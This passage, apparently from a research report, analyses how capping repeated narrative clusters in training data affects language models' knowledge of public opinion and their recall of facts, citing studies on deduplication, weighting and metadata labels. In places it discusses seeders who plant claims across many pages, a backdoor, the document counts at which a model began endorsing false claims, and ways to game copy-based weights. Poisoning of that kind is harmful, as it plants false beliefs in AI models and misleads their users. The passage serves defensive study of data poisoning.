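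These scores somewhat overstate what the models learned in training about how common views are. Half of the prompts included real survey results for up to five other questions from the same group, so part of the knowledge came from the prompt. On the American and book questions, GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204 and crowd workers' scored 0.250, but crowd workers are a weak benchmark because people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of the other political party.

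In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the option to which a model assigned the largest percentage was not the one it was most likely to pick. A developer who checked only the stated percentages after down-weighting could therefore miss a change in the answers the model gives, or vice versa.

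Liu and colleagues also measured how spread out the answers were, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all options are equally common). Across six models and three survey collections, real groups' answers averaged 0.75. The models' stated percentages were too even, averaging 0.85, and their probabilities for the answer letters were too concentrated, averaging 0.32.

High scores are hard to interpret because the stated percentages are so evenly spread. One model's stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in all but one of the 66 countries and regions, although the model had trained on almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is close to evenly spread, and so were the model's guesses. The two methods were also about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer. Much of the advantage of stated percentages may therefore come from even guesses, and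 a capped model could keep that advantage without having learned which view is more common.

### Judging what other people think

Surveys of this kind cover topics that interest pollsters. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked about more ordinary beliefs. They asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether most other people would. There were 4,407 statements, each rated by about 23 people. They then asked 35 models the same two questions.

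The models' answers to the two questions differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on sayings. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with the statement about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 57% of the raters did. Such cases may be rare because a model's own leaning largely determines its prediction about others. If so, a cap that changed the leaning would change the prediction too. Alternatively, most of the statements may have been easy, with one answer that was both plausible and popular. The second question was only about the majority view, so these results don't show whether a model can tell a view held by 55% of people from one held by 95%.

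Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's probability of a "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. They scored each statement by how much the people in this population agreed about it and how well they knew that they agreed. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.13, lower than the older GPT-3.5's 0.33.

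van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, asked about frequency directly. They started with false claims about the climate that three models had correctly labelled as false, and rewrote them in hedged forms, for instance as a question or with "it is believed that" in front. The models stopped labelling the claim false in about 25% of cases overall and about 50% of cases with phrases about belief. (A sentence that says people believe something can be true even if the belief is false, so some of those changes are reasonable.) The models also rated, from 1 to 100, "how frequently people make a statement of this type".

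Claims that the models rated as more common were less likely to get the verdict "false". For GPT-4o, each extra point in the frequency rating multiplied the odds of a verdict other than "false" by 1.071, so ten points roughly doubled them. For the other two models, ten points raised the odds by about 28% and 61%. The ratings explained little of the variation in verdicts, especially in those two models. The study can't show whether the ratings were accurate, because nobody knows the true frequencies. The results suggest that a model's judgements of how common a claim is and whether it is true are not fully separate. A seeder who made a claim look common might therefore also make it look more credible, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't vary the training text.

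Models do much better at predicting average judgements of everyday behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 555 Americans rated from 0 to 9 how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read on a bus. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each of 555 such pairings of behaviour and situation, and its estimates explained 89% of the variation. They were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. GPT-5 later did better than 97.8% of participants, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7%.

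The comparison favours the models, because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who knew exactly what others thought but disagreed would score badly. Strimling and colleagues argue that a participant's rating largely reports a shared standard. That is plausible for a question about laughing at a funeral, but less so for a disputed political question. Even so, explaining 89% of the variation is impressive, given that few pollsters ask about these things.

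Two results from 2026 suggest limits to what models know about how common views are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies and reports that models make societies look more alike than they are. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that models' answers about how people react to broken norms vary less than people's own answers, and that open models greatly overestimated how often people would respond with gossip.

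Models make moderate errors about opinions on climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tests whether models can predict how willing people in 125 countries believe their compatriots are to contribute money. Given only a country's name, Claude and Llama were off by 7–8 percentage points on average. When Claude was given the share of people actually willing to contribute, its error fell to about 5 points. The models relied heavily on this survey figure, as one would expect if text describing public opinion helps them more than the amount of text expressing it.

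### Whether the counts are worth keeping

One argument that a cap would lose little is that a few people produce most opinionated text. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used data from Debate.org, a site where people voted for one side of a debate. The 14% of voters with at least five usable votes (5,775 of 40,280) cast 62% of the total. Writing a page takes more effort than voting, so authorship could well be more concentrated. Nine small models also did little better than chance at predicting how a user voted when given no information about that user. If they had learned from web text which side usually wins each debate, they should have done better, though Debate.org's users may not resemble the people who write web text.

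*Reporting bias* is a further problem. People tend to write about what is unusual, disputed or interesting, and leave out what everyone takes for granted. A belief that almost everyone holds can therefore appear on fewer pages than a fringe belief that people enjoy arguing about. Some of GPT-4.5's mistakes in the study of social norms fit this pattern. It rated the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7. Few writers would mention such a thing. It rated running at a football game at 7.8, while people rated it at 4.6, perhaps because text about football often describes players running but rarely spectators. These explanations are guesses, as Strimling and colleagues did not trace the errors to training text.

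One reason to keep the counts is that surveys never cover most of the views people hold about local disputes, products or small professions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) also suggests that the text in news, social media and comment pages may represent the public better than the people who agree to answer a pollster, and gives this as a reason to test models against polls. There are some grounds for doubt, because a small share of people write much of this text. But a biased count can still be better than none, particularly for telling a view with many independent supporters from one with hardly any.

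Which side is right depends partly on how divided the public is. If both views on a question have more than K pages, a cap gives each of them half of the text. Let h be the percentage of people who hold the more popular view and p its page share. The cap brings the text closer to public opinion only if

p < 50 or p > 2h − 50

and otherwise moves it further away.

The cap would probably help with one case in the Supreme Court survey, on whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. 53.6% of respondents agreed with the court that states could not. Here 2h − 50 is 57.2, so the cap brings the text closer to respondents' views unless the majority view's share of pages is between 50% and 57.2%. Suppose activists wrote most of the pages, and 90% of the pages supported the court. The uncapped text would overstate support for the court by 36.4 points, while the capped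 text would understate it by 3.6.

The opposite happens with the statement "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", which 89% of the raters in the commonsense study accepted. Suppose that 80% of the pages that take a position on it agree. The uncapped text is then 9 points too low and the capped text 39 points too low. For any view held by at least 75% of people, 2h − 50 is 100 or more, so the cap helps only if most of the pages take the minority's side. Reporting bias could produce that situation, but it would have to reverse the majority rather than just shrink it. (The page shares in both cases are invented, and only the survey figures are real.)

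A cap is therefore more likely to help on questions that divide the public evenly and to do harm where most people agree. A developer would already need to know public opinion to apply the cap only where it helps. Even when the mix of views in the capped text happens to be close to the public's, it doesn't show which view is more common.

The cap can also bring the overall figure closer to the truth while distorting the figures for particular groups. In the case about religious gatherings, 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the court, and overall support was 53.6%. Suppose that each group's pages match its opinions exactly, but Republicans wrote 90% of the pages. Support in the uncapped text is then 72.6%, although a model could still learn the right figure for each party from pages that reveal the author's politics. A cap that keeps equal random samples of pages for and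 against the court lowers overall support to 50%, but it also multiplies the odds of support within each party by 0.38. Support in the capped text falls to 56.4% among Republicans and 13.4% among Democrats, so a model that imitated either group would understate that group's support.

None of the opinion studies above trained models both with and without a cap. A direct test would take questions with known survey results, remove reports of those surveys from the corpus, and train two base models that differ only in the cap. Asking both models what percentage of people hold each view would show whether their knowledge of how common a view is depends on how often it appears in the training data. If the reports stayed in the corpus, both models could repeat the published figures, which could hide the cap's effect on questions that have never been polled. The test should also include some questions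 on which the public largely agrees, because a model that always guessed near 50% would do well on evenly divided ones.

### How post-training narrows the answers

Instruction tuning and preference training reward a single good reply, so they can narrow the spread of a model's answers whatever the corpus contained. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuned models matched people's answers better on questions where most people agreed, but worse where people disagreed. Tuning went from helping to hurting at a spread of about 0.8 on Liu and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two options. So on average, tuning might help a model reproduce a 90/10 split, but would probably make it worse at reproducing the 53.6/46.4 split in the court case.

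Nguyen and colleagues likewise suspect that tuning is why many models give probabilities near 0 or 1 to statements that divide people. Tuning data can also have a political slant. Ceron and colleagues found 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's instruction data, compared with fewer than two in its pretraining text, though a smaller share of the instruction data was political.

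Some researchers blame safety training in particular. In *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias*, Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), of the company Emotia, had models predict how individuals answered the World Values Survey from facts such as age, religion and country. A less moderated version of Llama 3 scored about 5 percentage points higher than the ordinary one across population groups, and the gap for Llama 3.1 was just under 2 points. But in their main comparison, the less moderated version of Mistral 7B scored 53% and the ordinary one 63%. The versions also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that safety training is the cause.

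Narrowing can hide the effect of one weighting rule and exaggerate that of another. As a rough illustration, suppose tuning cubes the ratio between two answers' probabilities. A base model that gives A 90% would give it 99.9% after tuning, and one trained with the power rule, which gives A 75%, would give it 96.4%. Users would hardly notice the difference. A cap that leaves A and B tied is riskier, because tuning would enlarge any small accidental difference between them. A base model that happened to give B 52% would give it 56% after tuning, and one that gave B 60% would give it 77%.

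Post-training could completely separate the three abilities when the topic is public fear of AI. If a developer trained an assistant to discuss the dangers of AI in a calm and balanced way, its own answer would reflect the developer's policy rather than the balance of the training text, and a thousand imitated replies might all be calm too. The assistant might still give a reasonable figure for the share of adults who fear AI if it had learned one from poll reports. To find out how a cap affected the model's knowledge of public opinion, the developer would have to test the base model too, and ask for percentages as well as opinions.

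## Factual recall and the number of times a fact is seen

A cap on narrative clusters also applies to pages about ordinary facts, such as thousands of accounts of the same battle. Nobody disputes the date of the battle, so there is no balance of views to protect, but the capped data may contain the date too few times for the model to learn it.

### Why recall rises with repetition

Training on a page that gives the date makes the model slightly more likely to predict it. Before the next such page, the model trains on a lot of other text, which changes many of the same parameters and can undo part of the gain. When the date appears often, the model sees it again before much of the gain is lost.

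Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how recall varies with the number of times a fact is seen, using models that are now old. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

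People who could read the relevant article did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. The documents therefore do cause the recall, but this test removed all of them, whereas a cap leaves up to K. The document counts are also rough, because in a sample of 300 questions, only a third of the matching documents contained enough information to answer.

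Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled how many times a model read each fact during training (its number of *exposures*). They invented people with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits to store, and the five facts together take about 47. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly four million people after 1,000 exposures, and two million after 100.

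In most of these experiments, the wording changed between exposures. The program picked one of 50 sentence templates for each fact and shuffled the sentences, so a model was almost never trained on the same biography text twice. The results are therefore more relevant to narrative clusters than a test with exact copies, though wording varies much more between independent authors than between these templates.

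The halving of stored knowledge may understate the harm from fewer exposures, because every text in those runs contained facts to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk", the useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures fell to a twentieth of the level reached after 100 exposures without junk. With junk and 1,000 exposures, it was only 1.3 times below that level. So in mixed text, going from 1,000 exposures to 100 cut the stored knowledge about 15-fold. Web text is also mixed, so a cap could do more harm than the first experiment suggests. Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, and putting the source website's name in front of each page may have a similar effect.

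*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects later estimates of storage, which go up to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the contents of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. But using that capacity fully would take around 1,000 exposures to each fact, so the number of exposures probably limits recall of many facts more than the size of the model does.

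The number of pages that state a fact doesn't fully determine whether a model will recognise it. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the OLMo 2 models on relations that work in both directions, such as being siblings. One model accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego, although the same pages support both sentences. The models generally did better when the sentence began with the name that appeared more often in the training corpus. When both names appeared more than 100,000 times, the order made no significant difference.

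The score counts "yes" answers to true statements, so the result may only reflect a tendency to answer "yes" more often when a question opens with a familiar name. If it does reflect factual recall, capping how often the best-known story about a person appears could also weaken recall of other facts about that person, because the name would appear less often.

### When a cap lowers a fact's exposures

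A fact can appear in several clusters, and on only some of the pages in each. Its number of exposures in one pass over the weighted text is

exposures = Σ f · m

where the sum runs over clusters, m is a cluster's effective count and f is the fraction of its pages that state the fact. Suppose 12,000 pages give the date of a battle. The table shows how many exposures remain for different groupings, if every page in these clusters gives the date.

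| Clusters that contain the 12,000 pages | Cap of 1,000 | Power rule, α = 0.5 | Keep one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1,000 | 110 | 1 |
| One of 9,000 pages and 30 of 100 | 4,000 | 395 | 31 |
| 60 of 200 pages | 12,000 | 849 | 60 |

In the last row, the date appears in biographies of generals, histories of regiments, guides to nearby villages and other pages, and the cap removes nothing. A cap therefore doesn't reduce exposures to facts that many kinds of page mention in passing, such as the capital of France. But the power rule and the keep-one rule do, because both shrink small clusters.

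The cap does the most damage to details that only a few pages in a large cluster mention. Suppose all 12,000 pages form one cluster and 2% of them name the bridge where the fighting began. The cap cuts the name's exposures from 240 to about 20, while the date still has 1,000. Under the keep-one rule, the name has a 2% chance of surviving. Scaling the loss instead of deleting pages would keep all 240 mentions, each at a twelfth of its normal weight. Whether a model learns as much from 240 mentions at that weight as from 20 at full weight is an open question.

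### Six treatments of repeated passages

The most direct test of recall comes from Wang and colleagues at Tencent, whose rule keeps fewer copies of a passage once it has become very common. They trained a model with about 30 billion parameters on six versions of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, using 294.9 billion tokens in each run. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the average over eight benchmarks.

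| Treatment of FineWeb-Edu | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 25.87 | 78.75 | 51.89 |
| Remove near-identical documents | 27.65 | 77.92 | 51.51 |
| The same, then keep one copy of each repeated passage | 24.32 | 77.36 | 52.14 |
| The same, then the graded Tencent rule | 28.14 | 78.89 | 52.90 |
| The same, then delete repeated strings within each shard | 28.67 | 78.06 | 52.79 |
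| Graded rule alone | 27.01 | 78.06 | 52.92 |

Keeping one copy of each passage gave the lowest scores on both sets of factual questions, 3.8 points below the graded rule on Natural Questions and 1.5 points below it on TriviaQA. The two versions found repeats in the same way and differed only in how many copies they kept. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, keeping one copy scored slightly higher than the graded rule (60.2% against 59.4%), so its lower factual scores don't look like a general drop in quality.

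The margins are small, and Wang and colleagues give one score per version without error bars. If they used the usual test set of about 3,600 Natural Questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about one point from the choice of questions alone. A gap of 3.8 points is then unlikely to come from that choice, though two training runs on the same data can also differ. The half-point lead of string deletion over the graded rule could easily be due to chance. Document deduplication also raised one factual score by 1.8 points and lowered the other by 0.8, so removing copies did not consistently worsen recall.

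Each training run read only part of its corpus, so keeping one copy of a passage did not guarantee that the model would see it. After document deduplication, the corpus held about 1.01 trillion tokens and a run read 29% of them, so a passage with 33 copies would come up nearly ten times. Under the graded rule, a passage of 256 characters keeps seven of those copies and would come up about 2.3 times. Under the keep-one rule, the corpus shrinks to 800 billion tokens and a run reads 37% of them, so the model would more likely than not miss the passage.

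Fewer exposures may not be the whole explanation. The program masks numbers before it looks for repeats, so it treats two lines that differ only in a year as the same passage. Keep-one then deletes one of them, even though they state different facts. The graded rule uses the same masking but keeps more of these lines. Deleting repeated strings doesn't involve masking, and it gave the highest score on Natural Questions. It also removes nearly all copies of very common strings, at least in the idealised version that Wang and colleagues analyse, so those copies probably didn't matter much for recall. That fits their finding that the most common passages are mainly templates.

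None of the six versions limited how often a narrative could appear. If a hundred authors gave the date of a battle in their own words, the keep-one rule would keep all hundred sentences, but a narrative cap of ten would remove 90 of them. For a fact told mainly in one story, a low narrative cap could remove more exposures than the strictest rule in the test.

### Copies as a sign of quality

Keeping one copy also discards information about which pages people thought worth copying or keeping online. In experiments for FineWeb, an English web corpus from 2024, deduplicating the whole corpus at once didn't always improve a model. Wang and colleagues report that keeping one copy of each repeated line did worse in these experiments than removing near-identical documents within each crawl separately.

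Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, looked for the reason. They used different methods to draw samples of 138 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens with many duplicates, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample.

| How they drew the sample | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Documents at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
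| One copy of each document, then at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Whole groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |

A random sample of less than 4% of the corpus rarely contains the same document many times. But a document with 20 copies has about 20 times the usual chance of being included, so random sampling favours widely copied documents without repeating them much. Random sampling did better than giving every document an equal chance, so the number of copies was useful for choosing documents. Training on all the copies did far worse than either method.

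The MMLU column exaggerates the differences, because random guessing would get 25% and models of this size were only beginning to score above that. In models with 12 billion parameters, deduplication lowered the average by 1.7 points and MMLU by 1.5. The best sample for the smaller models, with scores of 46.1 and 46.0, kept one copy of each document that ranked high on both number of copies and a quality classifier.

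Two open corpora use the number of copies to decide how often to repeat a document. One of them, *FineWeb2*, keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies and records the cluster's size. The paper reports that quality was lowest among documents with no copies and those with the most copies, so documents are given weights from 1 to 10 based on the quality found at each cluster size. The pipeline was tested on models with 1.46 billion parameters in nine languages. Deduplication helped much more in some languages than in others, and the weights improved results even where it had hardly helped.

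TxT360, a corpus from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, also repeats documents according to their number of copies. The institute's K2 team used a simplified version of this method for the 70-billion-parameter model described in *K2-V2* (2025). The table compares the weights the team gave English web pages with the logarithmic rule, m = 1 + ln n, and lists each group's share of the whole training mix.

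| Copies found | K2 weight | 1 + ln n | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 1.7–2.6 | 18.7% |
| 6–100 | 5 | 2.8–5.6 | 18.4% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 5.6–7.9 | 0.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 10 | above 7.9 | 0.007% |

The K2 team chose its weights by rule of thumb and small trials, but they stay close to the logarithm. K2 gives the most copied documents its highest weight, 10, while FineWeb2 gives them a low one. FineWeb2's choice seems better founded because it follows measured quality. The K2 team's own inspection also supports it, since clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually held disclaimers, terms and conditions and similar templates. But such documents make up so little of the K2 mix that their weight can hardly have affected the model.

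The K2 mix offers further evidence that copied pages are better on average. A quality filter selected about 22% of the web documents as the best. By dividing each group's share of the mix by its weight, we estimate that about 49% of the text in this part had more than one copy, compared with about 24% of the rest. This assumes that the team applied the weights the same way throughout each part.

Copies in these corpora often come from repeated crawls of the same page rather than from a second publisher. TxT360 combines 99 crawls of the web, so a page that stays online and hardly changes can be collected many times. The K2 team treats the number of years a page persists as a sign of quality, but a seeder can produce the same sign by publishing copies or leaving pages online. Under the K2 weights, 20,000 different pages that each appear once count as 20,000 documents. If the seeder instead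 published 10,000 texts twice each, they would count as 30,000, because each pair gets a weight of three. Leaving all 20,000 different pages online for two crawls would raise the count to 60,000, although genuine pages that last as long gain just as much.

### The case for removing repeats

Repetition also harms the rest of what a model learns. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web text. In each run, nine-tenths of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the rest came from exact copies of a smaller set of documents. They varied the size of that set, so a run could repeat many documents a few times or a few documents thousands of times.

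The loss on new text was usually highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a set of 4.5 million tokens. That model did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the computation. If the repeated tenth of the data had merely taught the model nothing, about 10% of the computation would have been wasted, so the repeats must also have interfered with learning from the other text. For the smallest model, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, which wasted 19% of the computation.

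The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. Extending the fitted curve gives about eight repeats at 7 billion parameters. Beyond about 60 billion it gives less than one, which makes no sense, and Chudnovsky and colleagues don't offer the curve as an exact prediction for very large models. Even so, the trend is a reason for caution about the K2 weights, under which a 70-billion-parameter model is trained on more than a third of its mix at least three times. K2's benchmark results were good, but they don't show how it would have done without the repeats.

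Some of the harm from repetition also depends on the training settings. Fang and colleagues trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens and scored them on the same 22 tasks. One pass over the text gave a score of 55.0, and ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 48.9. Doubling the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, raised the second score to 52.3.

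Kazdan and colleagues argue that exact repeats are only part of the problem. Their comparison of texts with translations suggested that rewordings act more like copies in stronger models. They also computed embeddings for about 190 million educational documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. The similarity rose slowly as samples grew to about a million documents, but much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size. Larger models therefore train on corpora with many more near-equivalents and are also better at recognising them.

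To estimate the effect of repetition, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models did about as well as expected even with small pools, but larger ones fell increasingly short. The team could not train models large enough to recognise equivalent texts, so they used exact copies as a pessimistic substitute. Neither this experiment nor the comparison with translations tested ordinary paraphrases.

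Their theory gives a formula for the number of independent documents that n documents are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/U)

Here U is the number of different meanings in the text, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how much a document's effect on the parameters depends on its meaning rather than its wording. For a single narrative, U is 1. If ρ were 0.1, a thousand tellings would be worth about ten independent documents, and adding more could never raise the total above ten. If ρ were 0.5, the limit would be two. This looks like a strong argument for a very low cap.

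However, the formula measures how much varied information the documents supply, whereas recall depends on the information they share. If a thousand accounts of a battle all shift the parameters towards the same date, the later accounts add little to the model's general ability but still make the model more likely to recall that date.

The freed space can also improve recall of rarer facts. As a rough guide, suppose each tenfold change in exposures changes accuracy by ten points, as in the BLOOM results. Reducing one fact from 12,000 exposures to 1,000 then lowers accuracy on questions about it by about 11 points. The 11,000 freed exposures could give 110 rare facts another 100 each. If each started with ten exposures, accuracy on them would rise by about ten points, so on these figures the cap would be well worth using. But the developer would need to find more pages about rare facts or repeat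 the few that exist, and the model may learn less from repeated pages than from new ones.

### Copies compared with independent accounts

Repeated exposure to a fact probably has much the same effect whether the texts are copies or different accounts of the same story. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and still found that models stored more knowledge with more exposures. A narrative cap is therefore likely to weaken recall of facts that appear mainly in one story, even if no two accounts share a sentence.

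The link between copies and quality is much less likely to hold for narrative clusters. People who copy a page or keep it online show some regard for that text, but a large narrative cluster isn't evidence of such regard, since one seeder may have written all of it. A developer who gave pages in large narrative clusters more weight because of the *FineWeb2* or *K2-V2* results would be rewarding seeders without any evidence that the pages are better.

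Repeating a narrative in different words probably does some of the harm that repeating exact copies does. A model can memorise an exact copy word for word, but a new account of the same events contains new sentences to predict and perhaps new details. Capping the number of accounts should therefore bring less benefit than removing exact copies, yet it removes at least as many exposures to the facts.

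If K were 100, low enough to block the simple backdoor described earlier, a fact told in only one story would get 100 exposures per pass. At that level, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much as they could, and far less in mixed text. Setting K to 1,000 would keep the story's main facts near the level at which those models stored as much as they could. It would also stay below the 2,000 to 10,000 documents at which the model of Slocum and colleagues began to endorse false claims. These results only tentatively suggest a useful range for K, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on short biographies, while Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on long documents that each repeated the claim.

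## Ways to limit influence and keep the counts

A uniform cap on cluster size shrinks a popular view as much as a story someone planted across many pages, and the capped text no longer shows how large either cluster was. A developer could record each cluster's original size, or choose more carefully which pages to count and which clusters to cap.

### Storing the size of each cluster

The easiest step is to record each cluster's size before removing anything. Three corpora include these sizes in different forms, all for near-identical copies rather than narratives.

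*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama-V2, a collection of 113 billion web documents in five languages. The collection keeps the raw text and leaves filtering to its users. It doesn't state cluster sizes, but users can rebuild the clusters and count their members from the MinHash signatures it includes for several levels of similarity. Its list of exact duplicates is less useful for counting because it comes from a Bloom filter, which shows only whether a text has probably appeared before, not how often.

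Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, object that many developers fix the influence of frequency before designing the training mix, either by leaving some near-copies in the corpus or by repeating documents by a roughly logarithmic recipe. The xGen team at Salesforce instead stores the number of times each document occurs and decides how to use that count when sampling. It also keeps several versions from each cluster of near-copies, so that a document chosen for repetition can appear in different wordings. The team separately records how many crawls a document appeared in and how many different domains carried it.

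The European Portuguese corpus in *Fine PT-PT Web* stores a capped weight for each document, which hides differences in cluster size above the cap. But its software can keep every duplicate and tag it with its cluster's ID and full size. The pipeline removes near-copies twice, first within each of 71 collections and then across them, so a developer who wants true totals has to carry the cluster sizes from the first pass into the second. If a page has 100 copies in each of two collections, the first pass leaves one copy in each, and the second pass finds a cluster of only two.

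A model trains on the text, so it learns nothing from cluster sizes stored in a separate field. If a developer caps A, B and S at 1,000 pages each, the model comes out the same whether or not the developer records their original sizes of 90,000, 10,000 and 20,000. If the developer uses the sizes for sampling, they affect the model only as weights, with all the trade-offs of weighting. The record is still worth keeping because it lets a developer retrain under a different rule, and several of the other remedies need it.

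### Labels in the training text

A model can learn from a count only if the count is in its training text. Each page making claim A could begin with a line such as "Pages making this claim: 90,000". If each claim were then capped at 1,000 pages, the three claims would have equal amounts of text, but the labels would still show how many pages each claim had originally.

Most research on such labels has used web addresses. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name in front of it for the first 90% of training but not the last 10%, so that the model would also work without the names. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tasks. A model trained without domain names averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach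 56.7%. They ran each configuration only once.

Replacing each domain name with a random string also gave a score of 56.7%. The label's meaning therefore seems to matter less than which documents share the label. An arbitrary cluster number might bring the same general benefit, although it wouldn't show the model the cluster's size.

Later results are more mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that a model trained with full web addresses needed 40% less text to match an ordinary one, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the two models averaged 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported for their two-stage method, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite.

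How detailed the label is matters too. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that labeling text with a three-level quality score did not raise a model's average (46.6%, compared with 46.7% without labels), while a score at least ten times finer raised it to 47.3%. If the same holds for cluster size, a number would work better than "large" or "small". But none of these experiments included cluster-size labels, so we can only guess how they would affect a model's knowledge of how common views are.

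The label's position also matters. Gao and colleagues computed no loss on the labels, so their models learned to use a domain name but not to produce one. *Beyond URLs* also tried putting labels at the end of the document and trained the model to predict them from the text. The best of these labels, a free-form description of topic and format, also raised the average to 47.3%. A count in that position would train the model to read an argument for A and then predict "90,000". This is close to learning how common a view is, though the count is of pages rather than people.

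Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling unlabelled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on artificial languages with 32 possible combinations of grammar rules. In some runs, half of the training sentences began with labels that named the rules. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it finished the sentence grammatically.

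| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 83.0% |

The models trained with labels could not infer which rules applied when they had little text to go on. This limitation matters for questions about how common a view is, because users will usually ask them briefly and without a label.

A label could also distinguish sources instead of counting them. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles that began with their web address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether changing the country in the prompt shifted the model's preference in the right direction. At 3 billion parameters, it did so in 24.1% of question pairs for the model trained with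 labels, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on the same articles without labels and given the same prompts. The gain is small, but the labelled model also predicted text from every continent better, so it had learned to distinguish several regional patterns. A model might likewise learn that one group of websites makes claim S while most others make claim A, but users would benefit only if they said whose view they wanted.

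The best evidence that labels protect recall comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that putting a special token in front of useful texts greatly reduced the harm from junk. After 300 exposures, recall of labelled facts matched the level reached after 100 exposures without junk, while recall of unlabelled facts was still only a third of that level. Labels might therefore make up for some of the exposures that a cap removes. But the labelled facts in that experiment were also the ones that were repeated, since the average junk biography appeared less than once. A seeder's website also repeats its claims, so a model could learn to treat its address as a sign of text worth learning.

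The more basic problem is that a stated count repeats the seeder's inflated number. The label on S would correctly give 20,000, and a model that relied on the labels would treat S as twice as common as B. At best, it would recover the unweighted page shares. Seeders could also write false labels into their own pages. The developer can prevent this by enclosing real labels in reserved markers, as both studies from Fan's group do, and deleting those markers from web text.

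### Counting publishers

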